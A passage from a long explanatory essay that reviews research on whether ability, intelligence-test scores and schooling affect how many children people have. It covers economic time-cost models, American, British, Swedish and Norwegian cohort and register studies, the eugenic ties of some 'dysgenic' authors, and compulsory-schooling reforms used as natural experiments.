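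The gradient should be steeper among poorer people too, but only if σ lies between ½ and 1. If σ is ½, a raise of a given size reduces family size by the same amount at any wage. If σ is ⅔ and *a* is set so that a wage of 1 again gives three children, a raise from 1 to 2 reduces family size by 0.8 of a child, and a raise from 3 to 4 reduces it by 0.5. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui turned to the model after finding stronger links between polygenic scores and family size among poorer and single people, so those links are not an independent test of it.

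The theory also implies that abler people are as fond of children as anyone else. This is hard to check, because people allow for the cost when they say how many children they want. The two people in the table have the same *a*, but one would say three and the other two. A lower number from abler people is therefore no evidence for the divergence argument unless the question holds circumstances fixed. Becker ran into this problem in the 1950s. A survey in Detroit asked about the ideal family for a young couple with a standard of living like the respondent's own, and richer people gave higher numbers. An earlier survey asked about the average American couple, and richer people gave lower numbers. The question about an average couple comes closer to holding circumstances fixed, but Becker objected that nobody could tell what income the respondents had in mind.

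People might also want different numbers of children for reasons unrelated to ability. Jones and colleagues contrast people who want large families with people who would rather spend on travel, expensive restaurants and sports cars. In their model, those who expect to have many children invest less in their own schooling and earn less later, so higher pay goes with smaller families even if σ is not below 1. With logarithmic satisfaction, though, talent for learning does not affect family size. Differences in taste could therefore explain why graduates have smaller families than other people, but not why people with high test scores do, unless the scores also reflect how much schooling people sought.

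### A parent who wanted only descendants

The negative gradient depends on people wanting things other than children. Suppose a woman wanted only to have as many descendants as possible, needed an income of 0.4 to live on, and gave each child a fifth of her time. At a wage of 1 she would work two-fifths of the time and raise three children. At a wage of 1.5 she could earn her 0.4 in a little over a quarter of the time, leaving time for 3.7 children. At a wage of 4 she could raise 4.5, and more if she spent extra earnings on nannies. Since she wanted to buy nothing else, she would use any rise in pay to have more children.

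The term *u*(*Y*) stands for everything else that people want to buy, such as comfort, travel and a house that impresses the neighbours. Many of these are proxies in the sense of the divergence argument. Economists who use the model therefore accept that people have goals other than leaving descendants. They deny only that ability changes those goals. In the model, ability instead raises the price of having children.

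In the model, the divergence argument holds in one of its two meanings, that abler people fall further short of the number of children they could raise. At a wage of 1, the woman in the table has three children, as many as the woman who wants only descendants. At a wage of 1.5 she has two, against 3.7. The shortfall grows with the wage even if satisfaction is logarithmic and family size stays constant, because the number she could raise goes up. A growing shortfall therefore doesn't show whether abler people want different things. With unchanged wants, greater earning power still leads to fewer descendants when parents do the childcare themselves, but it leads to larger families when someone else does it.

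The time-cost argument faces a different problem if parents care about how their children's lives go. A well-paid parent's children will probably be well paid too, so each child costs more but can also expect a better life. When Jones and colleagues add this to their model, following earlier work by Robert Barro and Becker, the higher cost and the higher benefit cancel, and family size no longer depends on the wage, whatever the value of σ. In that version, differences in how much people want children still produce a negative relationship between wages and family size.

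## Intelligence test scores and number of children

The divergence argument predicts that abler people of both sexes have fewer children than others, and that the gap grows as people gain options. Researchers have compared test scores with family size for about a century, and their findings have changed several times. Both families and the way researchers counted them changed over that period.

### Surveys of schoolchildren

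In the early twentieth century few adults had taken an intelligence test, but schools could test children in large numbers. Researchers asked each child how many brothers and sisters they had, and used the child's score to estimate the parents' scores. Children from larger families tended to score lower. Theodore Lentz reported in 1927 that the correlation between score and family size was −0.095 in one community and −0.41 in another.

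Studies that test schoolchildren and record the size of their families leave out adults who have no children. Suppose ten high scorers have two children each, while among ten low scorers five have four children and five have none. Both groups average two. A researcher who tested their children would find families of two among the high scorers and families of four among the low scorers, and would wrongly conclude that low scorers have much larger families. These studies also count large families more often, once for each child. If half the parents in a group have one child and half have three, the average is two, but the average child comes from a family of 2.5.

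Kolk and Barclay conclude from earlier research that people with low scores are more likely to be childless and also more likely to have a very large family. The school surveys missed the childless people and counted the large families several times.

Higgins, Reed and Reed published a correction in 1962, using records from Minnesota. Once they counted adults without children, almost no gradient remained (Kolk and Barclay, 2020). Their article's subtitle, "a paradox resolved", refers to the fact that average scores had not fallen as the school surveys implied they should. Reeve and colleagues left 15 articles based on children's scores out of their review because such samples miss adults without children. They included the Minnesota study but list its sample as restricted to parents, so their average probably does not reflect the correction.

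### The baby boom

Other American researchers of the 1960s traced adults whose schools had tested them years earlier. Carl Bajema traced men who had attended public schools in Kalamazoo, Michigan, and found that abler men had slightly more children. His data set is the only one of the 17 in the review with a positive correlation, but it covers 437 people and the result could be due to chance. Other studies of the time found a slight positive link or none. For a long time, men listed in *Who's Who in America* had unusually small families, but Dudley Kirk reported in 1957 that this was no longer true of those born after 1910.

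In 1972 Bajema and Frederick Osborn, a leader of the American eugenics movement, argued, much like Becker, that abler people had smaller families only until everyone else took up contraception too. They wrote that a trend towards higher intelligence "will probably continue in the foreseeable future" in the United States and other industrial democracies.

Their samples, as critics pointed out, consisted mostly of white people born between 1910 and 1940 around the Great Lakes, who had their families during or near the baby boom. Richard Lynn and Marian Van Court later compared vocabulary scores with family size in the General Social Survey, a national survey, and found a negative relationship in every American cohort born after 1900, although it was weaker for people born in the 1920s. The baby boom may therefore have weakened the negative relationship nationally without reversing it.

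### Negative results return

The forecast failed within about ten years. In 1982, Daniel Vining reported that among more than 10,000 Americans aged 25 to 34, those with higher scores again had fewer children. Many in the sample were too young to have finished having children, so his figures overstated the gap somewhat.

A better-known study followed people who graduated from high school in Wisconsin in 1957. They had taken an intelligence test at about 17, and the researchers counted their children at 35. In 1988 Robert Retherford and William Sewell found that IQ had a small negative effect on family size, considerably larger for women than for men. The selection differential was −0.81 IQ points. A year later, in *How Intelligence Affects Fertility*, they asked why the effect was negative and why it was stronger in women.

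Researchers used path analysis to separate the direct and indirect effects of IQ on family size. IQ might reduce family size directly, or it might lead to more schooling, which then reduces family size. Multiplying the strengths of the steps in an indirect route gives the size of its effect. In Wisconsin, IQ affected family size almost entirely through education.

Meisenberg (2010), in *The reproduction of intelligence*, repeated the analysis on a national sample from a US government survey. Participants were tested in 1980, when they were 15 to 23, and asked in 2004, when they were 39 to 47, how many children they had. The correlation between IQ and family size was −0.17 overall. Among white respondents, the largest group, the age-adjusted correlation was −0.16 for women and −0.07 for men. If the standard deviation of family size is 1.3 children, an extra 15 IQ points went with about 0.2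 fewer children among these women and about 0.1 fewer among the men.

The paths from IQ to number of children differed by sex. For women, an IQ one standard deviation higher went with 0.64 of a standard deviation more schooling, and one standard deviation more schooling went with 0.10 of a standard deviation fewer children. Multiplying these gives an effect through schooling of −0.07, the largest of any single route. The indirect effects, including those through income, marriage and attitudes to women's work, added up to −0.13, while the direct effect was only −0.03. For men, the direct effect was −0.07 and the indirect effects added up to −0.02, because schooling hardly affected how many children they had.

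Path analysis cannot show the direction of causation, because the researcher assumes it beforehand. Meisenberg assumed that schooling affects births, but births also affect schooling, and women with low scores tend to have children early. *The Effect of Cognitive Skills on Fertility Timing*, by Díaz Casanueva, reports that in one American cohort 69% of women in the lowest quarter of ability scores had their first child before age 22, compared with 22% in the highest quarter. Some of the effect that Meisenberg and the Wisconsin researchers attribute to schooling may therefore be the effect of births on schooling.

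Some intelligence tests are better than others at measuring *g*, the general ability that different mental tests have in common. Reeve and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the tests that measured *g* best also had the most negative correlations with family size, and they conclude that selection acts on general ability itself. Meisenberg found much the same pattern. Among white women, the correlation with number of children was −0.18 for word knowledge and −0.08 for a test of speed at matching codes. But he offers a simpler explanation, that the pattern comes from schooling. Psychologists designed intelligence tests to predict success at school, so the tests that measure *g* best also predict schooling best, and people with more schooling tend to have smaller families.

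The review also found a change over time that fits the divergence argument. The average correlation was −0.08 in American studies from before 1973, when the Supreme Court legalised abortion nationwide, and −0.14 in later studies. The change was clear only among women. Reeve and colleagues suggest that ability makes more difference when people have more control over births, although they add that the change may be part of a longer trend. Women's education may also explain it. Between 1960 and 1980 the number of college degrees awarded each year in the United States more than tripled, and women's share rose from 34% to 49%. The time-cost argument also predicts a steeper gradient as women's careers improve, so the American trend is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

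### Links to eugenics

Olneck and Wolfe (1977) observed in *Intelligence and Family Size* that fears of falling American intelligence return periodically, and that people have historically linked them to the belief that the less intelligent have more children. Researchers in this tradition call such a pattern "dysgenic", meaning harmful to the genetic quality of a population.

Much of the "dysgenic" literature came from authors with ties to eugenic advocacy. Lynn, a British psychologist, wrote the book *Dysgenics* and argued openly for eugenic policies. He helped to run *Mankind Quarterly*, a journal long associated with white supremacism, and later led the Pioneer Fund, an American foundation set up in 1937 to promote eugenics. Vining wrote for the journal and took grants from the fund. Two of the 17 data sets in Reeve and colleagues' review come from *Mankind Quarterly* articles with Meisenberg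 as first author. The more hopeful researchers of the 1960s had ties too. Bajema, like Higgins, Reed and Reed, published in *Eugenics Quarterly*.

These ties are a good reason to check the work, and much of it can be checked because Lynn, Van Court and Meisenberg analysed publicly available surveys designed by other people. The Wisconsin research had a grant from the US National Institutes of Health, according to Grantome, a database of research funding. In all of these sources, American women with higher scores had fewer children on average, regardless of the views of the person who did the calculation.

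Meisenberg estimated a selection differential of −1.63 IQ points for his whole sample and, assuming a heritability of 0.5, halved it to get a fall of about 0.8 points per generation. Earlier estimates for the late twentieth-century United States ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. He then projected that average IQ would fall by 2.9 points in a century and that the proportion of people with an IQ above 130 would fall by more than a third. These projections assume that fertility patterns and the environment will stay the same. By his own account, however, American fertility patterns had changed twice in the previous fifty years, and better environments had been raising scores by about 10 points per generation.

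Reeve and colleagues also warn of economic decline and "civil instability". Their 17 correlations do not support this warning, which rests on other claims, such as that reaction times have slowed and major inventions have become rarer.

### Swedish and Norwegian men

Swedish and Norwegian army records avoid many of the problems with surveys because they cover nearly every man and link him to his children in the birth register. Kolk and Barclay followed 779,146 Swedish men born from 1951 to 1967, almost all of them to the age of 50. Men in the lowest of the nine score bands, with an IQ below about 76, had 1.41 children on average, compared with 1.80 for all men and between 1.87 and 1.89 for men in the bands above the middle. Men with higher scores therefore tended to have more children, but nearly all of the rise came in the lower half of the scale.

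Childlessness explains most of the difference in family size. Men in the lowest band were about twice as likely as men in the middle band to have no children. Low scorers were also more likely to have five or more children, but such families were too rare to change the averages much. Low scorers were more likely to have had children with more than one woman. High scorers generally had their larger families with one woman, whereas sociobiologists might expect successful men to have more children because they attract more partners.

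A man's test score and number of children could both depend on the home he grew up in, so Kolk and Barclay compared full brothers. They measured how each man's difference from his brothers' average score was related to his difference from their average number of children. This removes the effect of anything brothers share, such as their parents' income or neighbourhood. Compared with brothers in the middle band, who had an IQ of about 100, men in the lowest band had 0.56 fewer children, men with an IQ of 81 to 89 had 0.12 fewer, and men in the highest band had 0.09 more.

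Comparing brothers roughly doubled the gradient, from 0.036 to 0.074 extra children for each higher score band. This is probably because boys from large families tend to score slightly lower and to have more children themselves, so comparing men from different families hides part of the positive link.

Comparing brothers does not remove things that differ between them. A childhood illness might lower one brother's score and also make it harder for him to find a partner. Kolk and Barclay suggest that poor health and disability matter most at the bottom of the scale, where the gap between brothers is widest. Personality matters as well. Swedish army psychologists rated recruits for social maturity and emotional stability, and *The Prospective Power of Personality Factors for Family Formation and Dissolution Processes* reports that men with low ratings later had fewer children, even with cognitive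 ability held constant. Men with the lowest rating for social maturity had 0.20 fewer children than men with a rating of 3. Allowing for income and education reduced the gap to 0.09.

Education does not explain the Swedish gradient, in contrast to the Wisconsin results. Kolk and Barclay found that high scorers had more children than low scorers among men with only primary schooling, men who finished secondary school and men with higher education. Bratsberg and Rogeberg chose not to divide the Norwegian men by education because doing so can create misleading links. A high scorer who left school at 16 is unusual, and whatever made him leave, such as bad health or a wish to start a family early, may also affect how many children he has. Even so, the Swedish result agrees with Meisenberg's finding that schooling barely affected family size among American men.

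Bratsberg and Rogeberg studied 953,692 Norwegian men born between 1950 and 1981. They had complete counts of children to the age of 50 for men born up to 1971 and used a statistical model to estimate later births for younger men. The differential in favour of higher scorers, about half an IQ point, showed no long-term trend, even though much else changed. The average number of children a man had by the age of 40 fell from 1.9 to 1.5, and fathers became three years older on average. Women's education and employment rose, contraception and abortion became easier to get, and divorce rates quadrupled.

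As in Sweden, the men with the lowest scores were the least likely to become fathers. Among fathers, higher scorers were more likely to have a second child, while lower scorers were more likely to go on to a third or fourth. Low scorers also had more of their children at a young age. Childlessness almost doubled over the period, with the largest absolute increase among low-scoring men.

Leaving out untested men makes the relationship between test scores and number of children look weaker in Norway, as it does in Sweden. In the early Norwegian cohorts, the records cover only 72% to 86% of men, and those without a score had about as few children as the lowest scorers.

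The claim that abler people of both sexes have fewer children is therefore false for these men. The prediction that wider options make the gradient more negative also fails, at least for men born in these three decades. Bratsberg and Rogeberg considered the related claim that welfare states raise the birth rates of less able people, and found no sign of this among men. The time-cost argument fits these results better, because it allows a flat or slightly positive gradient among men if their wives do most of the childcare. But it does not explain why so many of the lowest scorers have no children.

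### Studies of women's scores

Israel conscripts women as well as men, but Kolk and Barclay note that researchers have trouble getting access to its records. The evidence on women therefore comes from smaller samples, often of women who were still having children.

Yong and Kanazawa (2025) used a British survey of everybody born in one week of March 1958, who took 11 tests between the ages of 7 and 16. The correlation between women's scores and their number of children weakened from −0.34 at age 23 to −0.20 at 33. For men, it weakened from −0.21 to −0.09. The women with the highest scores had their first child at 27.9 on average, compared with 21.5 for the women with the lowest.

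The survey later interviewed the same people at 42, 47, 51 and 55, but Yong and Kanazawa do not report how many children they had at those ages. Their conclusion that intelligent people have fewer children is therefore based on counts that stop at 33 for the British sample and 29 for the American one. At 29, the highest-scoring American women had 0.43 children on average and the lowest-scoring had 1.50. An earlier paper on the British cohort, Kanazawa's *Intelligence and childlessness* (2014), did look at later ages. It found that an extra 15 IQ points reduced a woman's odds of ever becoming a mother by 21 to 25%, while Reeve and colleagues report that he found no such difference among the men at 47. Delayed childbearing therefore does not fully explain the gap among British women.

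*Biological and social reproductive factors and late‐life cognitive function* reports the test scores of Chinese adults aged 45 and over, after the women had finished having children. Women with more children had 62% lower odds of a high score. Most of that difference reflected education. After adjusting for schooling and childhood circumstances, the odds were 13% lower for women and 10% lower for men, though the result for men could be due to chance. Many of these people had their children under the one-child policy, which officials enforced more strictly in cities, where schools were better. Better-educated women might therefore have had fewer children even if they wanted just as many.

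*Fertility History and Cognition in Later Life* compares older parents of two with other older people. People with no children scored lower than parents of two, as did women with three or more children and men with four or more. When the researchers took social position into account, the gap disappeared for large families, halved for childless men and grew for childless women. The pattern resembles the Swedish one, in which low scorers were over-represented both among the childless and in the largest families, but here it appears in women too.

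Results also depend on which test people take. In *Associations between reproductive history, hormone use, APOE ε4 genotype and cognition*, a study of British women in middle age and later, women with more children had faster reactions and better visual memory but did worse on more complex tasks. The differences were tiny. Women who had their first child later scored higher on all six tests.

An intelligence test score from later life is weak evidence about whether ability affects family size. Raising children may change how a woman performs on a test at 60, and so may the schooling or jobs she gave up to do it. The British cohort and the American government survey are more useful because they measured ability when most respondents had no children.

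### Why the findings differ

The table below gives the correlation between test score and number of children for the samples of people tested when young. Bratsberg and Rogeberg, and Kolk and Barclay, report their results in other units, so the Norwegian and Swedish figures are rough conversions that assume a standard deviation of 1.3 children.

| People | Age at count | Women | Men | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
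| British, born 1958 | 23 | −0.34 | −0.21 | Yong and Kanazawa |
| British, born 1958 | 33 | −0.20 | −0.09 | Yong and Kanazawa |
| White Americans, born about 1957–65 | 39–47 | −0.16 | −0.07 | Meisenberg |
| Norwegian, born 1950–71 | 50 | no data | +0.05 | Bratsberg and Rogeberg |
| Swedish, born 1951–67 | 45 or over | no data | +0.06 | Kolk and Barclay |

Part of the disagreement comes from counting people's children before they have finished having them, which exaggerates the negative link between test scores and number of children much more among men than among women. In the two largest data sets in the review by Reeve and colleagues, with 317,755 and 6,370 people, the average age was below 45.

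Sex accounts for much of the rest. The registers cover only men, among whom the older studies with complete counts found a weak gradient or none. The register results are therefore compatible with a clear negative gradient among women, despite seeming to contradict a century of research. However, among Americans born before 1930, Lynn and Van Court found gradients of about the same size in men and women.

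Some samples also leave out low scorers. The Wisconsin study included only people who reached the final year of high school, so it missed the group whose childlessness produces most of the positive gradient in Sweden. A Swedish study with the same restriction would have found a flatter gradient. This cannot fully explain the difference between the countries, because the American government survey included low scorers and still found a slightly negative gradient among men. Surveys also rely on men to report their own children. If low-scoring men tend to leave out children they do not live with, the true American gradient is more negative than the survey data show, and the difference from Sweden is larger.

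That leaves a real difference between countries, of perhaps a sixth of a child for every 15 IQ points among men. Kolk and Barclay suggest that the spread of values explains it. In their account, high-status people were the first to favour small families in the twentieth century, and in Sweden the rest of the population has since come to favour them too. Most people there now want two or three children, and men with more resources and better prospects of finding a partner are more likely to have that many. Low-scoring men may want fewer children, or they may want as many but not have them. The registers can't be used to tell which, because they record births but not how many children people wanted.

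Kolk and Barclay expect the positive gradient to appear in other rich countries, as several earlier Scandinavian trends did. Osborn and Bajema made a similar forecast in 1972, for a similar reason, and it proved wrong for the next American cohorts. The Swedish and Norwegian evidence is much stronger than theirs, with far larger samples and a pattern that has held for decades, but it comes from two neighbouring countries with similar welfare states.

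## Schooling and number of children

The Swedish and Norwegian armies tested only men, but both countries record everyone's schooling, so researchers can compare how many children more and less educated people had, for women as well as men, in cohorts born over about thirty years. Schooling is only a rough guide to ability, but it usually brings better pay, so data on education are directly relevant to the time-cost argument.

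Better-educated people have usually had smaller families. In *Fertility trends by social status*, Skirbekk compared status with family size over several centuries and in many parts of the world. He found that as birth rates fall, people with high incomes or in high social classes go from having more children than everybody else to having the same number or fewer. More education, however, has gone with fewer children since records began in the early twentieth century. Fort, Schneeweis and Winter-Ebmer (2016), in *Is Education Always Reducing Fertility?*, note that the better-educated group had fewer children in more than 88% of Skirbekk's 528 samples, and that he saw no narrowing of the gap among women.

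*Education and Fertility*, Vasireddy's review of European research, describes the idea that educated women were the first to have small families. If other women then copied them, the gap in family size between more and less educated women should eventually close. Kolk and Barclay's account of Swedish men is similar, with small families spreading from high-status people to everyone else.

### The Nordic countries

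The gap has closed in three Nordic countries. Jalovaara, Neyer and colleagues (2018), in *Education, Gender, and Cohort Fertility in the Nordic Countries*, used the population registers of Denmark, Norway and Sweden and an 11% sample of Finland's. They grouped people born since 1940 by whether they had only basic schooling, had finished upper secondary school or had a tertiary qualification, such as a degree. They counted women's children at age 40, for those born up to the early 1970s, and men's at 45, for those born up to the late 1960s.

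Among women born in the 1940s, the least educated had the most children and the most educated had the fewest. Among women born around 1970, those at all three levels of education had practically the same number of children in Denmark, Norway and Sweden. Most of the change came from women with basic schooling having fewer children. Highly educated women had about as many children as before in Norway and Sweden, and more in Denmark. In Finland, women still had about a tenth of a child fewer for each step up in education. Fallesen and Mortensen report in *Women with shorter educations now have the fewest children* that the original pattern has since reversed in Denmark.

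The relationship between schooling and number of children hardly changed among men. Men with only basic schooling had the fewest children in all four countries and in every cohort, and the gap between them and other men widened somewhat in Denmark and Norway. Among the least educated men born in 1965–69, more than a third in Denmark and Finland and more than a quarter in Norway and Sweden had no children at 45.

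In the oldest cohorts, highly educated women were 4 to 9 percentage points more likely than the least educated to have no children. This reversed in the youngest cohorts, where the least educated women were the most likely to be childless, by 1 point in Finland and by up to 8 points in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, with the widest gap in Sweden. In those last three countries, childlessness has long been highest among the least educated men too.

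Part of the explanation is that the least educated group has become small and unusual. Between 36% and 51% of Nordic women born in the early 1940s had only basic schooling, compared with 6% to 13% in the youngest cohorts. Leaving school at 15 was common among girls in the 1950s, but a girl who did so in the 1980s may have been ill, had trouble learning, or come from a troubled home, any of which could also make it harder to find a partner later. Jalovaara and colleagues add that employers increasingly pass over people without qualifications, and that the least educated are the least likely to form a lasting partnership.

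The same movement between groups explains why average family size stayed fairly stable for men as a whole even though it declined, sometimes only slightly, in every educational group. Suppose half of all men have basic schooling and average 1.6 children, while the other half average 2.0, giving an overall average of 1.8. A generation later the groups average 1.5 and 1.9, but only a quarter of men have basic schooling, so the overall average is still 1.8.

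The gap in number of children between more and less educated women disappeared among those born around 1970, which is hard to reconcile with the divergence argument. These women had better contraception, more schooling and more interesting careers than their mothers, so if the argument were right, ability and education should have led them further from having children.

The time-cost argument explains this better. Nordic governments have supported parents with affordable day care and paid leave since the late 1960s. Cheap day care helps high earners most, as Kravdal and Rindfuss (2007) explain in *Changing relationships between education and fertility*. Suppose a day care place costs 10,000 a year and lets a mother return to work a year earlier. A doctor on 80,000 gains 70,000 by using it, while a cleaner on 35,000 gains 25,000. The doctor may pay for a better place, but the extra fee is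 usually much smaller than the difference in salaries.

Jalovaara and colleagues also suggest that the pay a mother loses may matter less than the income her family has left. A highly educated mother on leave loses more money than a poorly paid one, but her family can still live much as before, while the poorly paid mother may be unable to cover her expenses. In the economists' model, this corresponds to a σ above 1, which gives better-paid women larger families. Cheap day care was open to all Nordic parents, so it cannot explain why a growing share of the least educated have no children.

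The Nordic evidence also covers only women born by 1974. According to *Educational Enrollment, Attainment, and Fertility Decline* (2024), annual birth rates in Norway fell to record lows in the 2010s, and the women who were then in their twenties have not finished having children.

### Europe, the United States and China

In most other places, women with more education still have fewer children. Among European women born in the late 1960s, those with tertiary education had 0.36 fewer children than those with primary education, on average across 15 countries, according to *Educational field, economic uncertainty, and fertility decline in Finland in 2010–2019*. The gap in Finland was 0.16.

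For men, the pattern varies more. *Education, Other Socioeconomic Characteristics Across the Life Course, and Fertility* cites a comparison in which less educated men were more likely to be childless in 13 of 19 European countries. Outside the Nordic countries, some researchers have found that better-educated men have more children, and others that they have fewer or about the same number.

In the United States, more education has long gone with smaller families. The economists Hazan and Zoabi cite census research that found fewer children among better-educated wives, and among the wives of better-educated husbands, in every cohort of women born from 1826 to 1960. According to the Population Reference Bureau's *U.S. Women Delay Marriage and Children for College*, women aged 40 to 44 in 2008 had an average of 2.5 children if they had not finished high school, 2.0 if they were high school graduates,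 and 1.6 if they had a graduate or professional degree.

The Institute for Family Studies' *Fertility decline is broad based across education levels* has figures for later cohorts. The institute is a think tank that promotes marriage and family life.

| American women born | Age at count | Children, no college degree | Children, college degree | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–79 | 30 | 1.72 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
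| 1975–79 | 45 | 2.17 | 1.83 | 0.34 |
| 1980–84 | 40 | 2.10 | 1.71 | 0.39 |
| 1990–94 | 30 | 1.42 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

Graduates born in 1975–79 had about one child each on average after 30, while other women had less than half a child. More than half of the gap in number of children at 30 had therefore closed by 45. The gap at 30 was almost as large among women born in 1990–94, but nobody knows yet how much of it will close.

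Another article, the Institute for Family Studies' *The Education-Fertility Link May Be Weakening*, argues that the American gradient is fading. Women with a college degree are now as likely to marry as other women, and births have risen among the best educated, which Hazan and Zoabi connect with paid childcare. The table offers little support for a fading gradient. The gap for women born in 1980–84 is slightly larger than for those born five years earlier, although counting their children for another five years might reduce it. The table also groups all women with degrees together, so it could hide a rise in births among those with doctorates or professional degrees.

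In China, any link between schooling and number of children also reflects government limits on births, which were stricter in cities. In *The Impact of Education on Fertility During the Chinese Reform Era (1980–2018)*, Baizan and Nie (2024) studied women born from 1960 to 1989, analysing first and later births separately and considering how schooling interacted with the government's policies.

### Later first births and no births

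Highly educated women can have fewer children on average because more of them are childless, or because those who become mothers start late and stop sooner. But a group can also have fewer childless women and fewer children per mother. Suppose 12% of women with degrees and 20% of women with basic schooling are childless, roughly the gap in the youngest Swedish cohort, and both groups average 1.9 children. Then mothers with degrees average 2.2 children, and mothers with basic schooling average 2.4.

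Kravdal and Rindfuss studied each step in having a family separately for all Norwegians born from 1940 to 1964. In every cohort, better-educated women had their first child later and were more likely to remain childless. A late start leaves fewer years for a second or third child. They add that people who stay childless for longer may develop interests that compete with parenthood. This resembles the divergence argument, except that the interests come from waiting rather than from ability.

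Kravdal and Rindfuss then looked at how quickly mothers had a second and third child, allowing for their age at first birth. If many educated women have no children, those who do become mothers may be unusually keen on family life and so have a second child sooner. To account for this selection, the researchers modelled first, second and third births together and included a term for any unmeasured trait that makes a person more likely to have all of them. In the older cohorts, better-educated mothers were still less likely to have another child, but in the younger cohorts this difference had disappeared. The remaining gradient came from late starts and childlessness, and Jalovaara and colleagues later found that the difference in childlessness had reversed.

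Better-educated Norwegian men also started having children later, but they were less likely to remain childless, and in the younger cohorts they were increasingly likely to have a second and third child. Starting late therefore does not have to mean having a small family, although men have more years than women to catch up.

Women can also change when they have children without changing how many they have. Norwegian children born just after the school-entry cutoff start school a year later than those born just before it. According to *School Starting Age, Fertility, and Family Formation* (2024), both men and women born after the cutoff had fewer children between the ages of 15 and 30, then made up the difference. Fort and colleagues report that McCrary and Royer, who used school entry dates in California and Texas, also found no effect on the number of children. They also cite a caution from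 Duflo, Dupas and Kremer that pupils in the American comparison typically drop out at the same age, so those who start earlier get more schooling without spending more of their teens in class. A law that keeps girls in school for longer could therefore affect births differently.

### Births that end schooling

Meisenberg's path analysis left out the effect of births on schooling, which Kravdal and Rindfuss call a feedback loop. This effect can produce a negative gradient even if schooling has no effect on family size.

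In a hypothetical group of 100 girls who all plan to get a degree, ten have a baby at 18, drop out and eventually have an average of 2.6 children each. The other 90 graduate and have an average of 1.8. A researcher who saw only the final figures might conclude that a degree reduces family size by 0.8 children, when in fact the early births reduced the schooling.

Jalovaara and colleagues recorded education at 40 or 45, while an earlier Nordic study recorded it at 30. The choice of age did not substantially affect their results, although Nordic adults often return to study and many have children before they finish. This does not rule out an effect of childbearing on education, since a woman who left school at 18 because of a baby may still have no qualification at 30 or 40.

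A poor or unsettled home could also lead both to less schooling and to more children. Geruso and Royer, who studied a British school reform, point out that girls from disadvantaged families are more likely to become pregnant as teenagers and to leave school early. *Effect of family background on the educational gradient in lifetime fertility* used register data on Finnish women born in 1940–50. Those with basic education had an average of 1.94 children, and those with tertiary education had 1.73. Adjusting for measured features of their childhood homes, mainly their parents' social position, reduced the gap by 28%, to about 0.15. The measured features leave out other parts of home life, such as how warmly a mother spoke of having children.

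### Laws that kept girls in school

To learn whether schooling itself changes family size, researchers need people who got more of it for reasons unrelated to how many children they wanted. Laws that raise the school-leaving age come close to creating such a group. When England raised the age from 14 to 15 in 1947, girls born in 1934 had to stay in school a year longer than girls born in 1932. The two groups were otherwise much alike.

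Researchers estimate how much average schooling jumped with the first cohort under the new law, after allowing for the gradual rise already under way. They do the same for the average number of children, then divide the jump in children by the jump in schooling to get the effect of one extra year. Economists call the law an instrument. The method works only if the law affected births through women's schooling and in no other way. That assumption can fail, since the same law may keep a woman's future husband in school too. *Educational Expansions and Fertility*, a paper on the growth of Norwegian colleges, notes that researchers who studied a reform in Taiwan have challenged the assumption.

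Compulsory schooling laws delay motherhood. Black, Devereux and Salvanes (2008), in *Staying in the Classroom and out of the maternity ward?*, found that longer compulsory schooling reduced teenage births in both the United States and Norway. The NBER's *The Effect of Compulsory Schooling Laws on Teenage Births* (2005), which summarises an earlier version of their work, puts the reduction from compulsory schooling until 16 at 4.7%. If 200 of every 1,000 girls would otherwise have a baby before 20, about 190 would under such a law. Part of the reduction occurs because girls have less time and opportunity to start a family while they are in class.

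Whether women make up for these births later differs by country. In *Education and Fertility*, Monstad, Propper and Salvanes (2008) studied a Norwegian reform and found that first births moved from the teens to the twenties and, for a smaller group, to as late as 35 to 40. They found no evidence that women ended up with fewer children. In *The Effect of Education on Fertility*, Cygan-Rehm and Maeder (2013) found that German women who stayed in school longer under a similar reform did have fewer. Fort and colleagues put the German result at about 0.15 fewer children for each extra year of schooling, with childlessness 6 percentage points higher.

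Fort and colleagues studied England's 1947 law and eight reforms in Austria, Denmark, France, Italy and the Netherlands that lengthened compulsory schooling. Their sample was 11,696 women from two surveys of older Europeans, all born within ten years of the first cohort under each law. Each additional compulsory year raised the women's average schooling by about 0.7 years in England and 0.3 years on the Continent.

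In England, an extra year of schooling reduced the number of children a woman had by about 0.3. Multiplied by 0.7, this gives a fall of about 0.2 in the average for the affected cohorts. In continental Europe, an extra year raised the number of children by 0.2 to 0.3 and reduced childlessness by 5 to 11 percentage points. However, women with more schooling had fewer children in the same continental data, as is usual.

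Fort and colleagues suggest that the usual comparison misleads because women who care most about family life tend to leave school earlier. They calculate that for this to be the whole explanation, each extra year of schooling would have to go with a fall in family-mindedness of about a quarter of the scale, assuming the most family-minded women had one more child than the least family-minded. Four years of schooling would then separate the two extremes, which seems too strong a link.

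The size of the Continental effect is also doubtful. Only 12.3% of the women in the sample were childless, so it is hard to believe that one more year of schooling cut childlessness by 11 percentage points. Other models in the same paper give 4 to 5 points. The direction of the effect is more certain. When the researchers pretended that the reforms had happened three years earlier, they found no effect on births, and their results held up when they allowed for older women with large or small families dying sooner. Fort and colleagues could rule out a negative effect on the Continent however they modelled the trend over time.

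The English result comes from a single law. Girls born from 1933 onwards were also younger than their predecessors when war broke out, and with data from only one country, the researchers could not separate the law's effects from everything else that changed for that cohort. Studies of the same law can also disagree. After Britain raised the leaving age again in 1972, Geruso and Royer found that women had children later but found no significant change in the total number, while Braakmann, according to Fort and colleagues, found 0.27 more children for each extra year of schooling. In the United States, Leon found about a third of a child fewer per extra year.

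| Place | Reform | Change in children per extra year | Change in childlessness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | Leaving age raised, 1947 | about −0.3 | probably up, but imprecise | Fort and colleagues |
| Continental Europe | Eight reforms, 1936–75 | +0.2 to +0.3 | down 5 to 11 points | Fort and colleagues |
| Germany | Compulsory schooling lengthened | about −0.15 | up 6 points | Cygan-Rehm and Maeder |
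| Norway | Compulsory schooling lengthened | no clear effect | no figure | Monstad and colleagues |
| Britain | Leaving age raised, 1972 | no clear effect | no figure | Geruso and Royer |
| Britain | Leaving age raised, 1972 | +0.27 | no figure | Braakmann |
| United States | State schooling laws | about −0.33 | slightly up | Leon |

Fort and colleagues offer several reasons why England might differ from the Continent. English teenagers had more babies, so keeping them in school prevented more births. Childcare was scarcer in England, which made it harder to combine a job with a family. On the Continent, each extra year of schooling raised a woman's chance of ever marrying by about 5 percentage points, but in England it did not. The English schooling law came early, and in Europe and America better-educated women were generally less likely to marry in earlier years but more likely to in later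 ones.

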